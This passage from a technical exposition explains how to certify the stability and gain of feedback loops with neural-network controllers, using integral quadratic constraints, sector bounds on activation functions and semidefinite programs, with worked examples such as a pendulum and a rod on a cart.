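where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. The dissipation inequality is the same statement without the middle term. Dropping that term is legitimate at a given T only if it is nonnegative at that T, and dissipativity is a claim about every T. The proof therefore needs IQCs that hold at every finite time, which control theorists call hard. A soft IQC holds only for the integral from zero to infinity, and only for signals of finite energy. Waiting until T reaches infinity would not rescue the argument, because the proof would then have to assume that the signals in the loop have finite energy, and for a stability proof that is a large part of what it has to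 establish.

The distinction arises because published collections of IQCs, such as Megretski and Rantzer's, usually state the constraints in the frequency domain. Parseval's theorem, which equates a signal's energy over time with its energy over all frequencies, converts each constraint into an integral over infinite time. *Conditions for the equivalence between IQC and graph separation stability results* (2017) notes that one frequency condition can correspond to several choices of filter, and that all of these give a soft IQC but only some give a hard one.

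A delay can turn a hard constraint, which holds up to every finite time T, into a soft one, which is guaranteed only over the infinite horizon. Suppose we start from the norm bound with δ = 1, which is hard, and delay v by one second before comparing it with w. The delay doesn't change the total energy of v, so ∫₀^∞ (|v(t − 1)|² − |w(t)|²) dt ≥ 0 still holds for every block with a gain of at most 1. But for the block w = v, the integral up to T = 1 is negative if v is nonzero during the first second, because the delayed signal is still zero then.

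The static constraints in this section, such as those for norm bounds and sector bounds, have a negative semidefinite lower right block. If such a constraint holds over infinite time, it also holds up to every finite time T, provided the map from v to w is causal, meaning that its output never depends on future inputs. To see this, take any input v and set it to zero after T. By causality, w is unchanged up to T. After T, only w contributes to the integral, and its contribution is at most zero. Since the whole integral is nonnegative, the part up to T must be nonnegative too. *Scaled Graph Containment for Feedback Stability* (2026) states the equivalence for constant matrices with a positive upper left block and a negative lower right block. For filtered constraints with the corresponding sign pattern, a suitable choice of filter always gives a hard IQC, according to *Conditions for the equivalence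 between IQC and graph separation stability results*.

Some blocks have no convenient hard description, but other methods can handle them. *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018) proposes a notion between hard and soft IQCs, in which a quadratic term in the filter's final state may compensate for a negative integral. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) works with soft IQCs directly. Junnarkar and colleagues use only hard IQCs, and from here on "IQC" means a hard IQC.

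### Interval matrices

Engineers often know a plant's parameters only as ranges, such as a length to within a centimetre. In *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, Zhang and Xu (2025) consider the discrete-time plant x(t+1) = Ad x(t) + Bd u(t) and assume only a lower and an upper bound for each entry of Ad and Bd.

One example is a linearised pendulum with a length between 0.49 and 0.51 m. Before conversion to discrete time, the coefficient of the angle lies between about 19.2 and 20.0, and that of the torque between about 25.6 and 27.8. Both coefficients depend on the length, but an interval matrix lets each entry vary independently. The set therefore includes combinations that no pendulum has, such as the gravity term of a short pendulum with the torque term of a long pendulum.

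Zhang and Xu write the stability condition as a matrix inequality that is linear in Ad and Bd, and test it at the corners of the box of matrices, where every entry is at one of its two limits. Every matrix in the box is a weighted average of the corners, so if one P and one set of activation multipliers satisfy the inequality at all corners, they satisfy it everywhere in the box. The difficulty is the number of corners, which can reach 2^(n(n+m)) for n states and m control inputs. A pendulum with two states and one input has at most 64 corners, while a system with eight states and four inputs can have up to 2^96.

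Zhang and Xu therefore derive three conditions that take less computation and prove that if one of them has a solution, so do the other two. On a chain of three carts with uncertain springs and dampers, the corner test took 673 seconds and the fastest of the three conditions took 0.17 seconds. With four carts, the corner test had not finished after three hours, while the fastest condition took 0.32 seconds. The loss in accuracy was small, with the volume of the region from which the loop provably returns to equilibrium falling from 2,051 to 2,036 for three carts.

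Zhang and Xu present their approach as an alternative to IQCs, but it is closer to IQCs than it first appears. Let f be the deviation of an uncertain entry from the middle of its range, and let r be half the width of that range. The block w = fv then satisfies the norm bound |w| ≤ r|v|. The first of the less computationally demanding conditions has a positive weight for every uncertain entry, and these weights act as multipliers for such bounds. Junnarkar and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on adversarial training that pointwise quadratic constraints can also handle an unknown matrix from a polytope, the set of all weighted averages of finitely many matrices.

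### The controller in the same form

Junnarkar and colleagues split the controller in the same way as the plant and write it as

ẋk = Ak xk + Bkw wk + Bky y
vk = Ckv xk + Dkvw wk + Dkvy y
u = Cku xk + Dkuw wk + Dkuy y
wk = φ(vk)

and call it a recurrent implicit neural network (RINN). The subscript k marks what belongs to the controller. The state xk is its memory, vk contains the inputs of all its neurons, and wk contains their outputs. The function φ applies a scalar activation function to each component separately. The RINNs in both test cases have two states and 16 neurons. With one measurement and one control input, the nine matrices contain 19 × 19 = 361 weights.

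The controller is called implicit because the matrix Dkvw feeds the neurons' outputs wk back into their inputs with no delay, so the controller must solve wk = φ(Ckv xk + Dkvw wk + Dkvy y), where wk appears on both sides. If Dkvw = 0, the equation is explicit and the controller is an ordinary recurrent network with one layer. If the matrices that involve xk are zero, the controller has no memory. If Bkw and Dkuw are zero, the neurons have no effect on u and the controller is LTI.

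A feedforward network, in which signals pass from layer to layer without returning, also fits this form. Take two hidden layers without constant terms:

w₁ = φ(W₀y), w₂ = φ(W₁w₁), u = W₂w₂.

Stacking the layers as wk = [w₁; w₂] gives

Dkvw = [0 0; W₁ 0], Dkvy = [W₀; 0], Dkuw = [0 W₂], Dkuy = 0,

and no memory. The first row of blocks computes v₁ = W₀y and the second v₂ = W₁w₁. Every further layer adds one more weight matrix just below the diagonal of Dkvw. Since all entries on and above the diagonal are zero, the controller can solve the equation layer by layer, which is the usual forward pass.

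*Implicit Deep Learning* (El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues, 2019) also puts convolutional and residual networks into implicit form, along with max-pooling, which returns the largest of several numbers. Its max-pooling activation acts on groups of components, so constraints on single neurons don't apply to it directly. But max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), so a network can compute the same result with neurons that each act on one number.

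### Neurons as sector-bounded blocks

The common activation functions satisfy the same inequality as the sine, and they do so for every input. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(v), which lies between 0 and 1. Starting from tanh(0) = 0, the function therefore stays between zero and the line w = v on both sides of the origin. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), equals v for positive inputs and 0 for the rest, so its graph runs along the edges of the sector. Both functions lie in the sector [0, 1], and each neuron satisfies

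wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0.

For example, tanh(2) is about 0.96, and the product is about 1.0. For ReLU it is always exactly zero. Multiplying each neuron's inequality by 2Λᵢ with Λᵢ ≥ 0 and adding them up gives

2 Σ Λᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) = 2wᵀΛ(v − w) = [v; w]ᵀ [0 Λ; Λ −2Λ] [v; w] ≥ 0,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the weights. These activation multipliers are not parameters of the network. Any nonnegative values give a true inequality, so the solver can pick whichever values make the proof work. With 16 neurons it has 16 of them to choose.

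The sector constraint captures little of the activation function's shape. For an input of 2, it allows any output from 0 to 2, whereas tanh never exceeds 1. The certificate therefore covers every network with the same weights whose activation functions all lie in the sector, even if they differ between neurons. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026), for example, constructs and verifies tighter constraints for tanh on a given bounded range of inputs.

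### Well-posedness

An implicit equation can have no solution or several. El Ghaoui and colleagues illustrate this with a single ReLU neuron that feeds back into itself,

w = max(0, aw + b),

where b collects the contributions of the memory and the measurement. Let a = 2. If b = −1, both w = 0 and w = 1 solve the equation. If b = 1, nothing does, because w = 2w + 1 would require w = −1, which ReLU cannot produce. A controller with such a neuron would have an ambiguous output for some measurements and none for others. For a < 1 there is exactly one solution for every b.

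With many neurons, a sufficient condition is that some positive diagonal Λ satisfies

ΛDkvw + DkvwᵀΛ − 2Λ ≺ 0.

For a single neuron, this condition reduces to a < 1. *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) proves that the condition guarantees exactly one solution if the slope of every activation function lies between 0 and 1. The slope bound means that if two inputs to a neuron differ by Δvᵢ, the outputs differ by a Δwᵢ that satisfies Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0. This sector inequality for differences implies the ordinary sector inequality when φ(0) = 0. The converse is false, since the sine lies in the sector [0, 1] on [−π, π] but its slope falls to −1 at the ends of that range.

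Uniqueness takes only a few lines. Suppose that two vectors solve the equation for the same xk and y, and let Δw be their difference. The inputs of the neurons then differ by Δv = Dkvw Δw. Weighting the slope inequalities by 2Λᵢ and adding them gives

0 ≤ 2ΔwᵀΛ(Dkvw Δw − Δw) = Δwᵀ(ΛDkvw + DkvwᵀΛ − 2Λ)Δw.

The matrix on the right is negative definite, so Δw must be zero. Revay and colleagues prove that a solution exists by showing that solving the equation is equivalent to minimising a strongly convex function, which always has exactly one minimiser.

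The freedom to choose Λ matters even for simple networks. A feedforward network with one neuron in each of two layers and W₁ = −3 has Dkvw = [0 0; −3 0]. With Λ = I, the condition fails because the matrix [−2 −3; −3 −2] has determinant −5 and so is not negative definite. With Λ = diag(3, 1), the matrix becomes [−6 −3; −3 −2], which has determinant 3 and is negative definite. For any feedforward network, the condition holds if the diagonal entries of Λ shrink fast enough from layer to layer. Revay and colleagues use a similar 2×2 example to compare their condition with an earlier one that fixes Λ = I.

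A simpler test requires that the absolute values in each row of Dkvw add up to less than 1. El Ghaoui and colleagues show that this is sufficient, and Junnarkar and colleagues enforce it in the RINNs they train without a certificate, for comparison. The two-layer network above fails this test despite being well-posed, as does the single neuron with a = −5. The test's practical advantage is that when a network passes, repeatedly substituting w into the right-hand side converges to the solution. With a = −5 and b = 1, the solution is w = 1/6, but repeated substitution from w = 0 alternates between 0 and 1 and never converges, so the controller would need a better solution method.

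For certified controllers, Junnarkar and colleagues recommend the condition with Λ, since the dissipativity condition already contains its non-strict version. The non-strict version isn't enough by itself because it permits a = 1, for which w = max(0, w + b) has no solution if b > 0 and infinitely many if b = 0. The strict condition concerns only the controller. If u instantly affects the uncertainty block and the block instantly affects y, the loop contains a second implicit equation, and they assume that the whole loop is well-posed.

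### Biases and the equilibrium

Most neural networks add a constant, called a bias, to the input of each neuron. The RINN form can include biases if the measurement y is extended to [y; 1], so that the last column of Dkvy holds them. But Junnarkar and colleagues leave them out in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* so that the controller cannot shift the equilibrium.

The earlier plant ẋ = x + u + d, with e = x, shows the effect of a shift. Under the controller u = −3x − tanh(x), the loop rests at x = 0 when there is no disturbance. Adding a bias of 0.2 changes the loop to ẋ = −2x − tanh(x + 0.2) + d, which rests at about x = −0.066. With no disturbance, the output stays there and its energy grows without bound, whereas the gain guarantee limits that energy to the fixed value x(0)ᵀPx(0). The guarantee is therefore false for this loop at every γ, and no method of proof could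 establish it.

Activation functions with φ(0) ≠ 0 cause the same problem. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) equals 0.5 at v = 0 and lies outside the sector [0, 1], since it is positive for negative inputs. El Ghaoui and colleagues subtract φ(0) from the function, which puts the sigmoid in the sector but requires compensating bias terms elsewhere in the network.

The network can have biases if their effects cancel at the equilibrium. Zhang and Xu keep the biases and assume that the network's output is zero when the state is zero. They measure each neuron's input and output from their resting values v* and w*. The biases drop out of these differences, and the slope condition gives (w − w*)((v − v*) − (w − w*)) ≥ 0 for tanh and ReLU, wherever the resting point lies. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) centres its constraints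 in the same way. When the plant is uncertain, the zero-output assumption also makes x = 0 an equilibrium for every Ad and Bd in the set. A nonzero resting input would generally put the equilibrium in a different place for each plant, and a single function xᵀPx, which has its minimum at x = 0, could not prove convergence to all of them.

Leaving out the biases restricts what the controller can do. A tanh network without biases or memory computes an odd function, so reversing the sign of y only reverses the sign of u. That suits a pendulum, which behaves the same on both sides of the vertical, but not a plant that needs a stronger correction on one side than on the other. A ReLU network without biases or memory can treat the two sides differently, but doubling y always doubles u. If y is a single measurement, u is therefore one linear function of y for positive y and another for negative y,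 however many neurons the network has.

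## The matrix inequality that certifies the closed loop

The plant model and the controller model have the same form, and the measurement y does not depend directly on the control input u. They therefore connect by plain substitution. Putting the plant's equation for y into the controller's equation for u gives

u = Dkuy Cpy xp + Cku xk + Dkuy Dpyw wp + Dkuw wk + Dkuy Dpyd d.

Both y and u are now linear functions of the two states, the outputs of the blocks and the disturbance, so they disappear from the remaining equations. With x = (xp, xk), v = (vp, vk) and w = (wp, wk), the closed loop reads

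ẋ = A x + Bw w + Bd d
v = Cv x + Dvw w + Dvd d
e = Ce x + Dew w + Ded d
w = Δ(v),

where the stacked block Δ applies Δp to vp and the activation functions φ to vk. The substitution produces the nine matrices:

A = [Ap + Bpu Dkuy Cpy  Bpu Cku; Bky Cpy  Ak]
Bw = [Bpw + Bpu Dkuy Dpyw  Bpu Dkuw; Bky Dpyw  Bkw]
Bd = [Bpd + Bpu Dkuy Dpyd; Bky Dpyd]
Cv = [Cpv + Dpvu Dkuy Cpy  Dpvu Cku; Dkvy Cpy  Ckv]
Dvw = [Dpvw + Dpvu Dkuy Dpyw  Dpvu Dkuw; Dkvy Dpyw  Dkvw]
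Dvd = [Dpvd + Dpvu Dkuy Dpyd; Dkvy Dpyd]
Ce = [Cpe + Dpeu Dkuy Cpy  Dpeu Cku]
Dew = [Dpew + Dpeu Dkuy Dpyw  Dpeu Dkuw]
Ded = Dped + Dpeu Dkuy Dpyd

The matrix Dvw describes how the blocks affect each other without delay. In the rod on a cart, the uncertainty block receives the total force u + d, and the neurons contribute Dkuw wk to that force, so they affect the block immediately. The measured position does not depend directly on wp, so the block affects the neurons only through the motion of the cart. Therefore, Dvw = [0 Dkuw; 0 Dkvw].

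### Storage, constraints and supply in one inequality

Each part of Δ satisfies its own quadratic constraint. Let Mp = [Mvv Mvw; Mvwᵀ Mww] be the matrix for the plant's uncertainty, and suppose for now that its constraint is static. The neurons satisfy the sector constraint with the activation multipliers Λ. The weighted sum of the two is

λ [vp; wp]ᵀ Mp [vp; wp] + 2wkᵀΛ(vk − wk) = [v; w]ᵀ M [v; w],

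with

M = [λMvv 0 λMvw 0; 0 0 0 Λ; λMvwᵀ 0 λMww 0; 0 Λ 0 −2Λ].

This way of describing a complex system through constraints derived for its elementary components goes back to Megretski and Rantzer's *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints, Part I* (1995).

Lemma 2 of Junnarkar and colleagues then gives the test. The closed loop is dissipative with respect to the quadratic supply rate s(d, e) if there are P ⪰ 0, λ ≥ 0 and a diagonal Λ ⪰ 0 such that

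[AᵀP + PA  PBw  PBd; BwᵀP  0  0; BdᵀP  0  0]
+ [Cv Dvw Dvd; 0 I 0]ᵀ M [Cv Dvw Dvd; 0 I 0]
− [0 0 I; Ce Dew Ded]ᵀ X [0 0 I; Ce Dew Ded] ⪯ 0.

The first line is the storage term, the second contains the weighted constraints, and the third subtracts the supply. The matrix around M maps (x, w, d) to (v, w), and the one around X maps (x, w, d) to (d, e). In the original lemma, a single multiplier scales all of M. Junnarkar and colleagues later set it to 1, since the weights inside M can absorb it.

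The proof has three steps.

1. Take any trajectory of the loop and multiply the inequality by (x(t), w(t), d(t)) on the right and by its transpose on the left. The storage term becomes xᵀPẋ + ẋᵀPx, the rate of change of V(x) = xᵀPx. The other two terms become the weighted constraints and the supply, so at every moment
 V̇ + [v; w]ᵀ M [v; w] ≤ s(d, e).

2. Integrate from 0 to T:
 V(x(T)) − V(x(0)) + ∫₀ᵀ [v; w]ᵀ M [v; w] dt ≤ ∫₀ᵀ s(d, e) dt.

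3. Drop the integral on the left. It is nonnegative because the neurons satisfy their constraint at every moment and the plant's uncertainty satisfies its IQC up to every T. What remains is the dissipation inequality.

The order of the last two steps matters when Δp has memory, as in the flexible rod. The constraint on Δp then holds only for the integral, so V may temporarily rise faster than the supply.

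The same storage function V applies to every plant in the set, so they all have the same allowance V(x(0)). The certificate consists of the triple (P, λ, Λ) and the supply rate.

Adding a storage inequality to an inequality for a nonlinear block is a much older technique. *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017), a set of lecture slides from Lund University, uses it to prove the circle criterion, a classical stability test for an LTI system in feedback with one sector-bounded function. The proof treats the sector-bounded function as a dissipative system whose storage function is zero. Its supply rate cancels that of the LTI part, as with the two passive machines earlier.

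### What the multipliers do

The inequality must hold for every vector (x, w, d), including vectors that no loop in the set can produce, such as one where a neuron has input 1 and output −5. The multipliers make this requirement easier to meet. Each constraint's term is negative where w violates the constraint, which helps to satisfy the inequality, and positive or zero where w obeys it. A positive term makes the inequality harder to satisfy. A larger multiplier increases both effects.

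Without multipliers, the test would nearly always fail. The storage term has a zero in the diagonal block for w, and for the gain supply rate, the supply term adds nothing negative there. As in the stability test with X = 0, the rest of that block's row would then have to be zero, meaning w has no influence on V. The multiplier entries −2Λ and λMww add the negative terms this block needs.

The diagonal block for wk links the matrix inequality to well-posedness. This block is the sum of ΛDkvw + DkvwᵀΛ − 2Λ and other terms, which are positive semidefinite if Mvv ⪰ 0 and Xee ⪯ 0. In that case, if the block is negative semidefinite, then ΛDkvw + DkvwᵀΛ − 2Λ ⪯ 0, which is the non-strict form of the well-posedness condition.

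Control theorists call the use of such weights the S-procedure. The proof needs V̇ ≤ s(d, e) to hold whenever v and w obey the constraints. The matrix inequality replaces this implication with an unconditional inequality on a weighted sum, in which the weights act as Lagrange multipliers. The two are equivalent when there is a single quadratic constraint that some signals satisfy strictly, but with several constraints the implication can hold even if no choice of weights satisfies the matrix inequality. Junnarkar and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial training, accordingly state the implication as the condition to verify and the matrix inequality as only sufficient for it. Holicki and Scherer (2022), in *A Dynamic S-Procedure for Dynamic Uncertainties*, use dynamic Lagrange multipliers to construct constraints for blocks with memory.

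### One uncertain block and one neuron

The earlier plant ẋ = x + u + d with e = x is small enough to carry out the whole test by hand. Add an uncertainty wp to ẋ, about which we know only that |wp| ≤ 0.5|x|, and add a neuron to the controller:

ẋ = x + u + wp + d, u = −3x + wk, wk = tanh(x).

The closed loop is ẋ = −2x + wp + wk + d, and both blocks receive x as their input. With V = px² and the gain supply rate, the pointwise inequality reads

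2px(−2x + wp + wk + d) + λ(0.25x² − wp²) + 2Λwk(x − wk) ≤ γ²d² − x².

Collecting the coefficients in the order (x, wp, wk, d) turns this into

[1 − 4p + λ/4  p  p + Λ  p; p  −λ  0  0; p + Λ  0  −2Λ  0; p  0  0  −γ²] ⪯ 0.

The values p = 2, λ = 4, Λ = 2 and γ = 2 give

[−6 2 4 2; 2 −4 0 0; 4 0 −4 0; 2 0 0 −4].

This matrix is negative semidefinite because its quadratic form is a sum of negative squares:

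−(x − 2wp)² − 4(x − wk)² − (x − 2d)².

The loop therefore has an L2 gain of at most 2 for every uncertainty within the bound.

These four numbers come from a short minimisation. The last three diagonal entries are negative, so by the Schur complement the matrix is negative semidefinite exactly when

1 − 4p + (λ/4 + p²/λ) + (p + Λ)²/(2Λ) + p²/γ² ≤ 0.

The first bracket is smallest at λ = 2p, where it equals p. The term with Λ is smallest at Λ = p, where it equals 2p. The condition becomes 1 − p + p²/γ² ≤ 0, or γ² ≥ p²/(p − 1). The right-hand side has its minimum of 4 at p = 2. No other choice of P and multipliers gives a smaller bound.

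No better method could lower the bound either, because small signals attain it. All three squares are zero when wp = x/2, wk = x and d = x/2. The uncertainty set allows wp = 0.5x, and for small x the neuron's output tanh(x) is almost equal to x. The loop then behaves like ẋ = −0.5x + d, whose gain is 2. For example, a constant disturbance of 0.05 moves the state to 0.0993, a ratio of 1.99.

A poor choice of multiplier can make the test infeasible. If the engineer fixes λ = 1 and lets the other unknowns vary, the best choice of Λ is still p, and the condition becomes (p − 1)² + 0.25 + p²/γ² ≤ 0, which no p satisfies for any γ. The uncertainty contributes at most px² to V̇, but with λ = 1 the test uses the bound (0.25 + p²)x². Dividing the supply rate by 4 makes the test feasible again, because it divides the whole certificate by 4, giving p = 0.5, λ = 1 and Λ = 0.5. The scale of the supply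 rate therefore matters when a multiplier is fixed, though not when all of them are free. This applies to the rod on a cart, where the plant multiplier is fixed at 5 and Junnarkar and colleagues multiply the supply rate by 0.5.

### The same neuron with its sign reversed

With u = −3x − tanh(x) the neuron pushes the state towards zero instead of away from it. In the matrix only the entry that couples x and wk changes, from Λ + p to Λ − p. Choosing Λ = p makes it zero, so the neuron drops out of the condition, which becomes

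1 − 3p + p²/γ² ≤ 0.

The smallest γ is 2/3, at p = 2/3, λ = 4/3 and Λ = 2/3. The controller u = −3x, which has no neurons, gives the same condition and the same bound.

The neuron reduces the gain for small signals, where −tanh(x) is close to −x and the worst loop in the set behaves like ẋ = −2.5x + d, with a gain of 0.4. But tanh never exceeds 1, so the neuron's contribution is negligible against a large disturbance. The worst loop then behaves like ẋ = −1.5x + d, and the gain approaches 2/3. Because the L2 gain covers disturbances of every size, its true value is 2/3 for this loop too, and the test does not underestimate the neuron's benefit.

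The table shows the ratio x/d after the loop has settled under a constant disturbance, with the worst uncertainty wp = 0.5x.

| Constant disturbance d | u = −3x + tanh(x) | u = −3x | u = −3x − tanh(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.99 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.667 | 0.409 |
| 100 | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| Certified gain | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The three controllers are almost the same far from the origin. At small amplitudes, the neuron that pushes outwards is harmful and the one that pushes inwards is helpful, but a worst-case figure reflects only the harm.

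### Blocks that need a filter

The lemma covers static constraints. For a dynamic IQC, Junnarkar and colleagues move the filters out of the constraint and into the LTI part of the loop, and then apply the same lemma. They do this for constraints in which one filter Ψ₁ acts on v, another filter Ψ₂ acts on w, and the filtered signals ṽ and w̃ satisfy

∫₀ᵀ (|ṽ|² − |w̃|²) dt ≥ 0 for every T.

Both filters must be stable and have stable inverses. They start at rest and have the form

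ψ̇₁ = Aψ₁ ψ₁ + Bψ₁ v, ṽ = Cψ₁ ψ₁ + Dψ₁ v
ψ̇₂ = Aψ₂ ψ₂ + Bψ₂ w, w̃ = Cψ₂ ψ₂ + Dψ₂ w.

First, append the filter states to the state of the system, which becomes x̃ = (x, ψ₁, ψ₂). Next, solve the last equation for the original signal,

w = Dψ₂⁻¹(w̃ − Cψ₂ ψ₂),

and substitute this wherever w occurs. The outcome is an LTI system with input w̃ and output ṽ. The block that closes the loop is now Δ̃ = Ψ₂ΔΨ₁⁻¹, which recovers v from ṽ, applies the original block and filters the result. By assumption Δ̃ satisfies the static constraint with M = [I 0; 0 −I], so Lemma 2 applies to the new system.

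By Lemma 3, the conclusion for the transformed system also holds for the original. The substitution only renames signals, so from the same initial state and with the same disturbance, the two systems have the same x̃ and e. A storage function for one is therefore a storage function for the other. In a full design, the engineer transforms the plant before connecting the controller, and the controller never receives the filter states.

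The lagging actuator from the previous section illustrates the benefit. The controller commands v = −3x and the actuator delivers v + w, so ẋ = −2x + w + d. With the static norm bound, no certificate exists for any γ, because the bound allows an actuator that delivers nothing, which leaves the unstable loop ẋ = x + d. The earlier filter, ψ̇ = −100ψ + v with output z₁ = v − 99ψ, avoids this problem. Its inverse, ψ̇ = −ψ + z₁ with v = z₁ + 99ψ, is stable, and w needs no filter. The constraint ∫₀ᵀ (z₁² − w²) dt ≥ 0 is then static in z₁ and w.

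With λ = 2, the storage function

V(x, ψ) = 0.5x² + 99(ψ + 0.03x)²

certifies a gain of 0.6. The second term measures how far the filter is from the value −0.03x at which it would settle if x stood still. To verify the claim, write ζ = ψ + 0.03x and r = w + d. The terms in xζ cancel, and the pointwise inequality reduces to

−0.998x² + xr − 198ζ² + 5.94ζr − 2w² − 0.36d² ≤ 0.

For any x and ζ, the first four terms add up to at most 0.296r². The last two subtract at least 0.305r², however r is split between w and d. The best certificate with this filter lowers the bound to about 0.508, slightly above the 0.5 for a perfect actuator.

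The drawback of this method is that V depends on ψ. Since ψ carries a record of past commands, the plant's present state alone no longer determines the value of V. This causes no difficulty at time zero, because ψ(0) = 0 and the allowance is V(x(0), 0) = 0.589x(0)², which contains only the upper left entry of P. Yin and colleagues rely on the same fact when their SDP finds an ellipsoid in the joint space of plant and filter states and they take its slice at ψ = 0 as the safe set of initial plant states. They also leave w unchanged and insert the filter's output z directly into the inequality without inverting any filter, which suffices when the controller is fixed.

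Requiring P ⪰ 0 on the extended state can be stricter than necessary. *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* points out that the matrix inequality may have solutions but no positive definite one. Its relaxed IQC, which adds a term ψ(T)ᵀZψ(T) to the integral, also helps here, because the proof can then use V − ψᵀZψ as the storage function and only this difference has to be positive. Hu, Lacerda and Seiler modify the dissipation inequality for discrete-time systems with a similar aim. They prefer the dissipation form to the older input-output theory because it represents the internal states explicitly and so deals more directly with loops that do not start at rest. Pfifer and Seiler, in *Less Conservative Robustness Analysis of Linear Parameter Varying Systems Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, use a dissipation inequality to bound the worst-case gain of loops whose known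 part has matrices that depend on a varying parameter.

### Searching for a certificate when the controller is fixed

After training, the controller's weights are fixed, and so are the nine matrices of the closed loop. The unknowns are P, λ, Λ and, for the gain supply rate, γ². The matrix inequality is linear in these unknowns, so minimising γ² is an SDP. For the rod on a cart with a RINN of two states and 16 neurons, the matrix has 22 rows: four for the states, one for the uncertainty block, 16 for the neurons and one for the disturbance. If the plant multiplier λ is free, the solver has to find 28 numbers: ten entries of P, 16 activation multipliers, λ and γ².

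An uncertainty block often satisfies a family of constraints that share the same filter but have different matrices. When LMIs describe the family, the solver can choose the matrix along with P and the multipliers, as Yin and colleagues do. The block satisfies every constraint in the family, so a larger family can improve the bound without weakening the proof. The solver cannot also choose the controller's weights in this form of the inequality, because they multiply P and Λ, so training needs a change of variables.

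The size of the uncertainty does not enter linearly either. If the bound in the one-neuron example is |wp| ≤ δ|x| with δ unknown, the matrix contains the product λδ². But a certificate for one δ is valid for every smaller one, so an engineer can find the largest feasible δ by bisection. Junnarkar and colleagues suggest this for finding the largest stability margin of a given controller. In the example, the limit can also be computed by hand. With u = −3x + tanh(x), the certified gain is 1/(1 − δ), so certificates exist for every δ below 1. With the sign of the neuron reversed, the gain is 1/(2 − δ) and the limit is 2. Both limits are exact, because the closed loop has no finite gain when wp = δx and δ is at its limit.

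If the solver reports that the inequality is infeasible, no quadratic storage function can prove the requirement with these constraints, but the controller may still meet it. One example is the plant without uncertainty, ẋ = x + u + d, with the controller u = −0.5x − φ(x), where φ is a leaky ReLU that returns v for positive inputs and 0.9v for negative ones. The loop decays at a rate of at least 0.4 for both positive and negative x, so its gain is at most 2.5. But the sector [0, 1] also contains φ = 0, which would leave the unstable loop ẋ = 0.5x + d, so no P, Λ and γ satisfy the inequality. With the narrower sector [0.9, 1], which also contains this leaky ReLU, the inequality is feasible and certifies a gain of 2.5 for the same controller.

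## Training a controller that keeps its certificate

When the controller's weights are also unknown, they multiply P and Λ, so the matrix inequality is no longer an LMI. The weights can also multiply each other, through the plant constraint if Mvv ≠ 0 and through the supply rate if Xee ≠ 0.

No rearrangement in the same unknowns can produce an equivalent LMI, because the set of certified controllers is not convex. Take the plant ẋ = x + u with y = x, and two controllers without neurons:

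ẋk = −5xk + 2y, u = −4xk
ẋk = −5xk − 2y, u = 4xk.

The two controllers differ only in the sign of their state xk, so if xk starts at zero, they give the same u for the same y. Both stabilise the plant, with closed-loop eigenvalues of −1 and −3. Their average is ẋk = −5xk, u = 0, which leaves the plant unstable. If both controllers satisfied an LMI in P and the weights, their average would too, because the solution set of an LMI is convex.

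### One convex piece at a time

In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem by working on one convex piece of the set at a time. They used discrete-time models and a recurrent network controller with Dkvw = 0. They certified only exponential stability, meaning that the state shrinks at least as fast as ρᵏ, up to a constant factor, for a rate ρ < 1 that the engineer chooses.

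Gu and colleagues use the Schur complement to rewrite their stability condition so that the weights no longer multiply other unknowns, but the rewritten condition contains both P and P⁻¹. The solver works with Q = P⁻¹ as the unknown, and P = Q⁻¹ is not linear in Q. They therefore replace P with 2P̄ − P̄QP̄, where P̄ is the value of P from the previous training step. For a single state, this expression is the tangent to the curve 1/q at q = 1/p̄, which never rises above the curve. The condition with this replacement is therefore stricter than the original, so every solution is a valid certificate. They treat Λ in the same way.

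After each gradient step, the method projects the new weights by replacing them with nearby ones from the convex piece around P̄. The tangent touches the curve at P̄, so the previous controller always belongs to the next piece and the projection always has a solution. However, the expression 2P̄ − P̄QP̄ must be positive semidefinite, which implies P ⪰ P̄/2, so no single step can shrink P to less than half of its previous value.

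Gu and colleagues also extend the method to plants with an uncertainty block described by an IQC. In their plant model, the control input does not enter this block directly, so the weights never multiply the block's constraint matrix and the solver can choose that matrix too.

### The change of variables

Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, replaced the tangent with a change of variables that is lossless when the plant is LTI. They adapted it from a method for linear controllers that Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali published in 1997. The 2022 version allows implicit networks but still covers only exponential stability in discrete time. In 2024, Junnarkar and colleagues extended it to continuous time, general quadratic supply rates and plants whose uncertainty satisfies an IQC.

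The first step removes the terms in which weights multiply each other. It requires Xee ⪯ 0 and Mvv ⪰ 0, which permit the factorisations Xee = −LXᵀLX and Mvv = LpᵀLp. The terms then become the squares |LX e|² and |Lp vp|², both with a plus sign, and the Schur complement moves them into extra rows and columns. This would be impossible with a minus sign, since even the scalar constraint a − b² ≤ 0 describes the outside of a parabola, which is not convex. The condition on Xee also appears in the stability test, and norm bounds and the sector [0, 1] satisfy the one on Mvv.

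What remains is bilinear: P and Λ still multiply the weights. The second step assumes P ≻ 0 and a controller with as many states as the plant, and divides P and its inverse into square blocks of equal size:

P = [S U; Uᵀ ·], P⁻¹ = [R V; Vᵀ ·], Y = [R I; Vᵀ 0].

The dots stand for blocks that the derivation doesn't need. Because PP⁻¹ = I, the product PY equals [I S; 0 Uᵀ], which contains only parts of P, and YᵀPY equals [R I; I S]. If Y is invertible, multiplying the state rows and columns by Yᵀ from the left and by Y from the right does not change whether the inequality holds.

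In the third step, every remaining product of unknowns becomes part of a new variable:

NA = [SApR 0; 0 0] + [U SBpu; 0 I] [Ak Bky; Cku Dkuy] [Vᵀ 0; CpyR I]
NB = SBpu Dkuw + U Bkw
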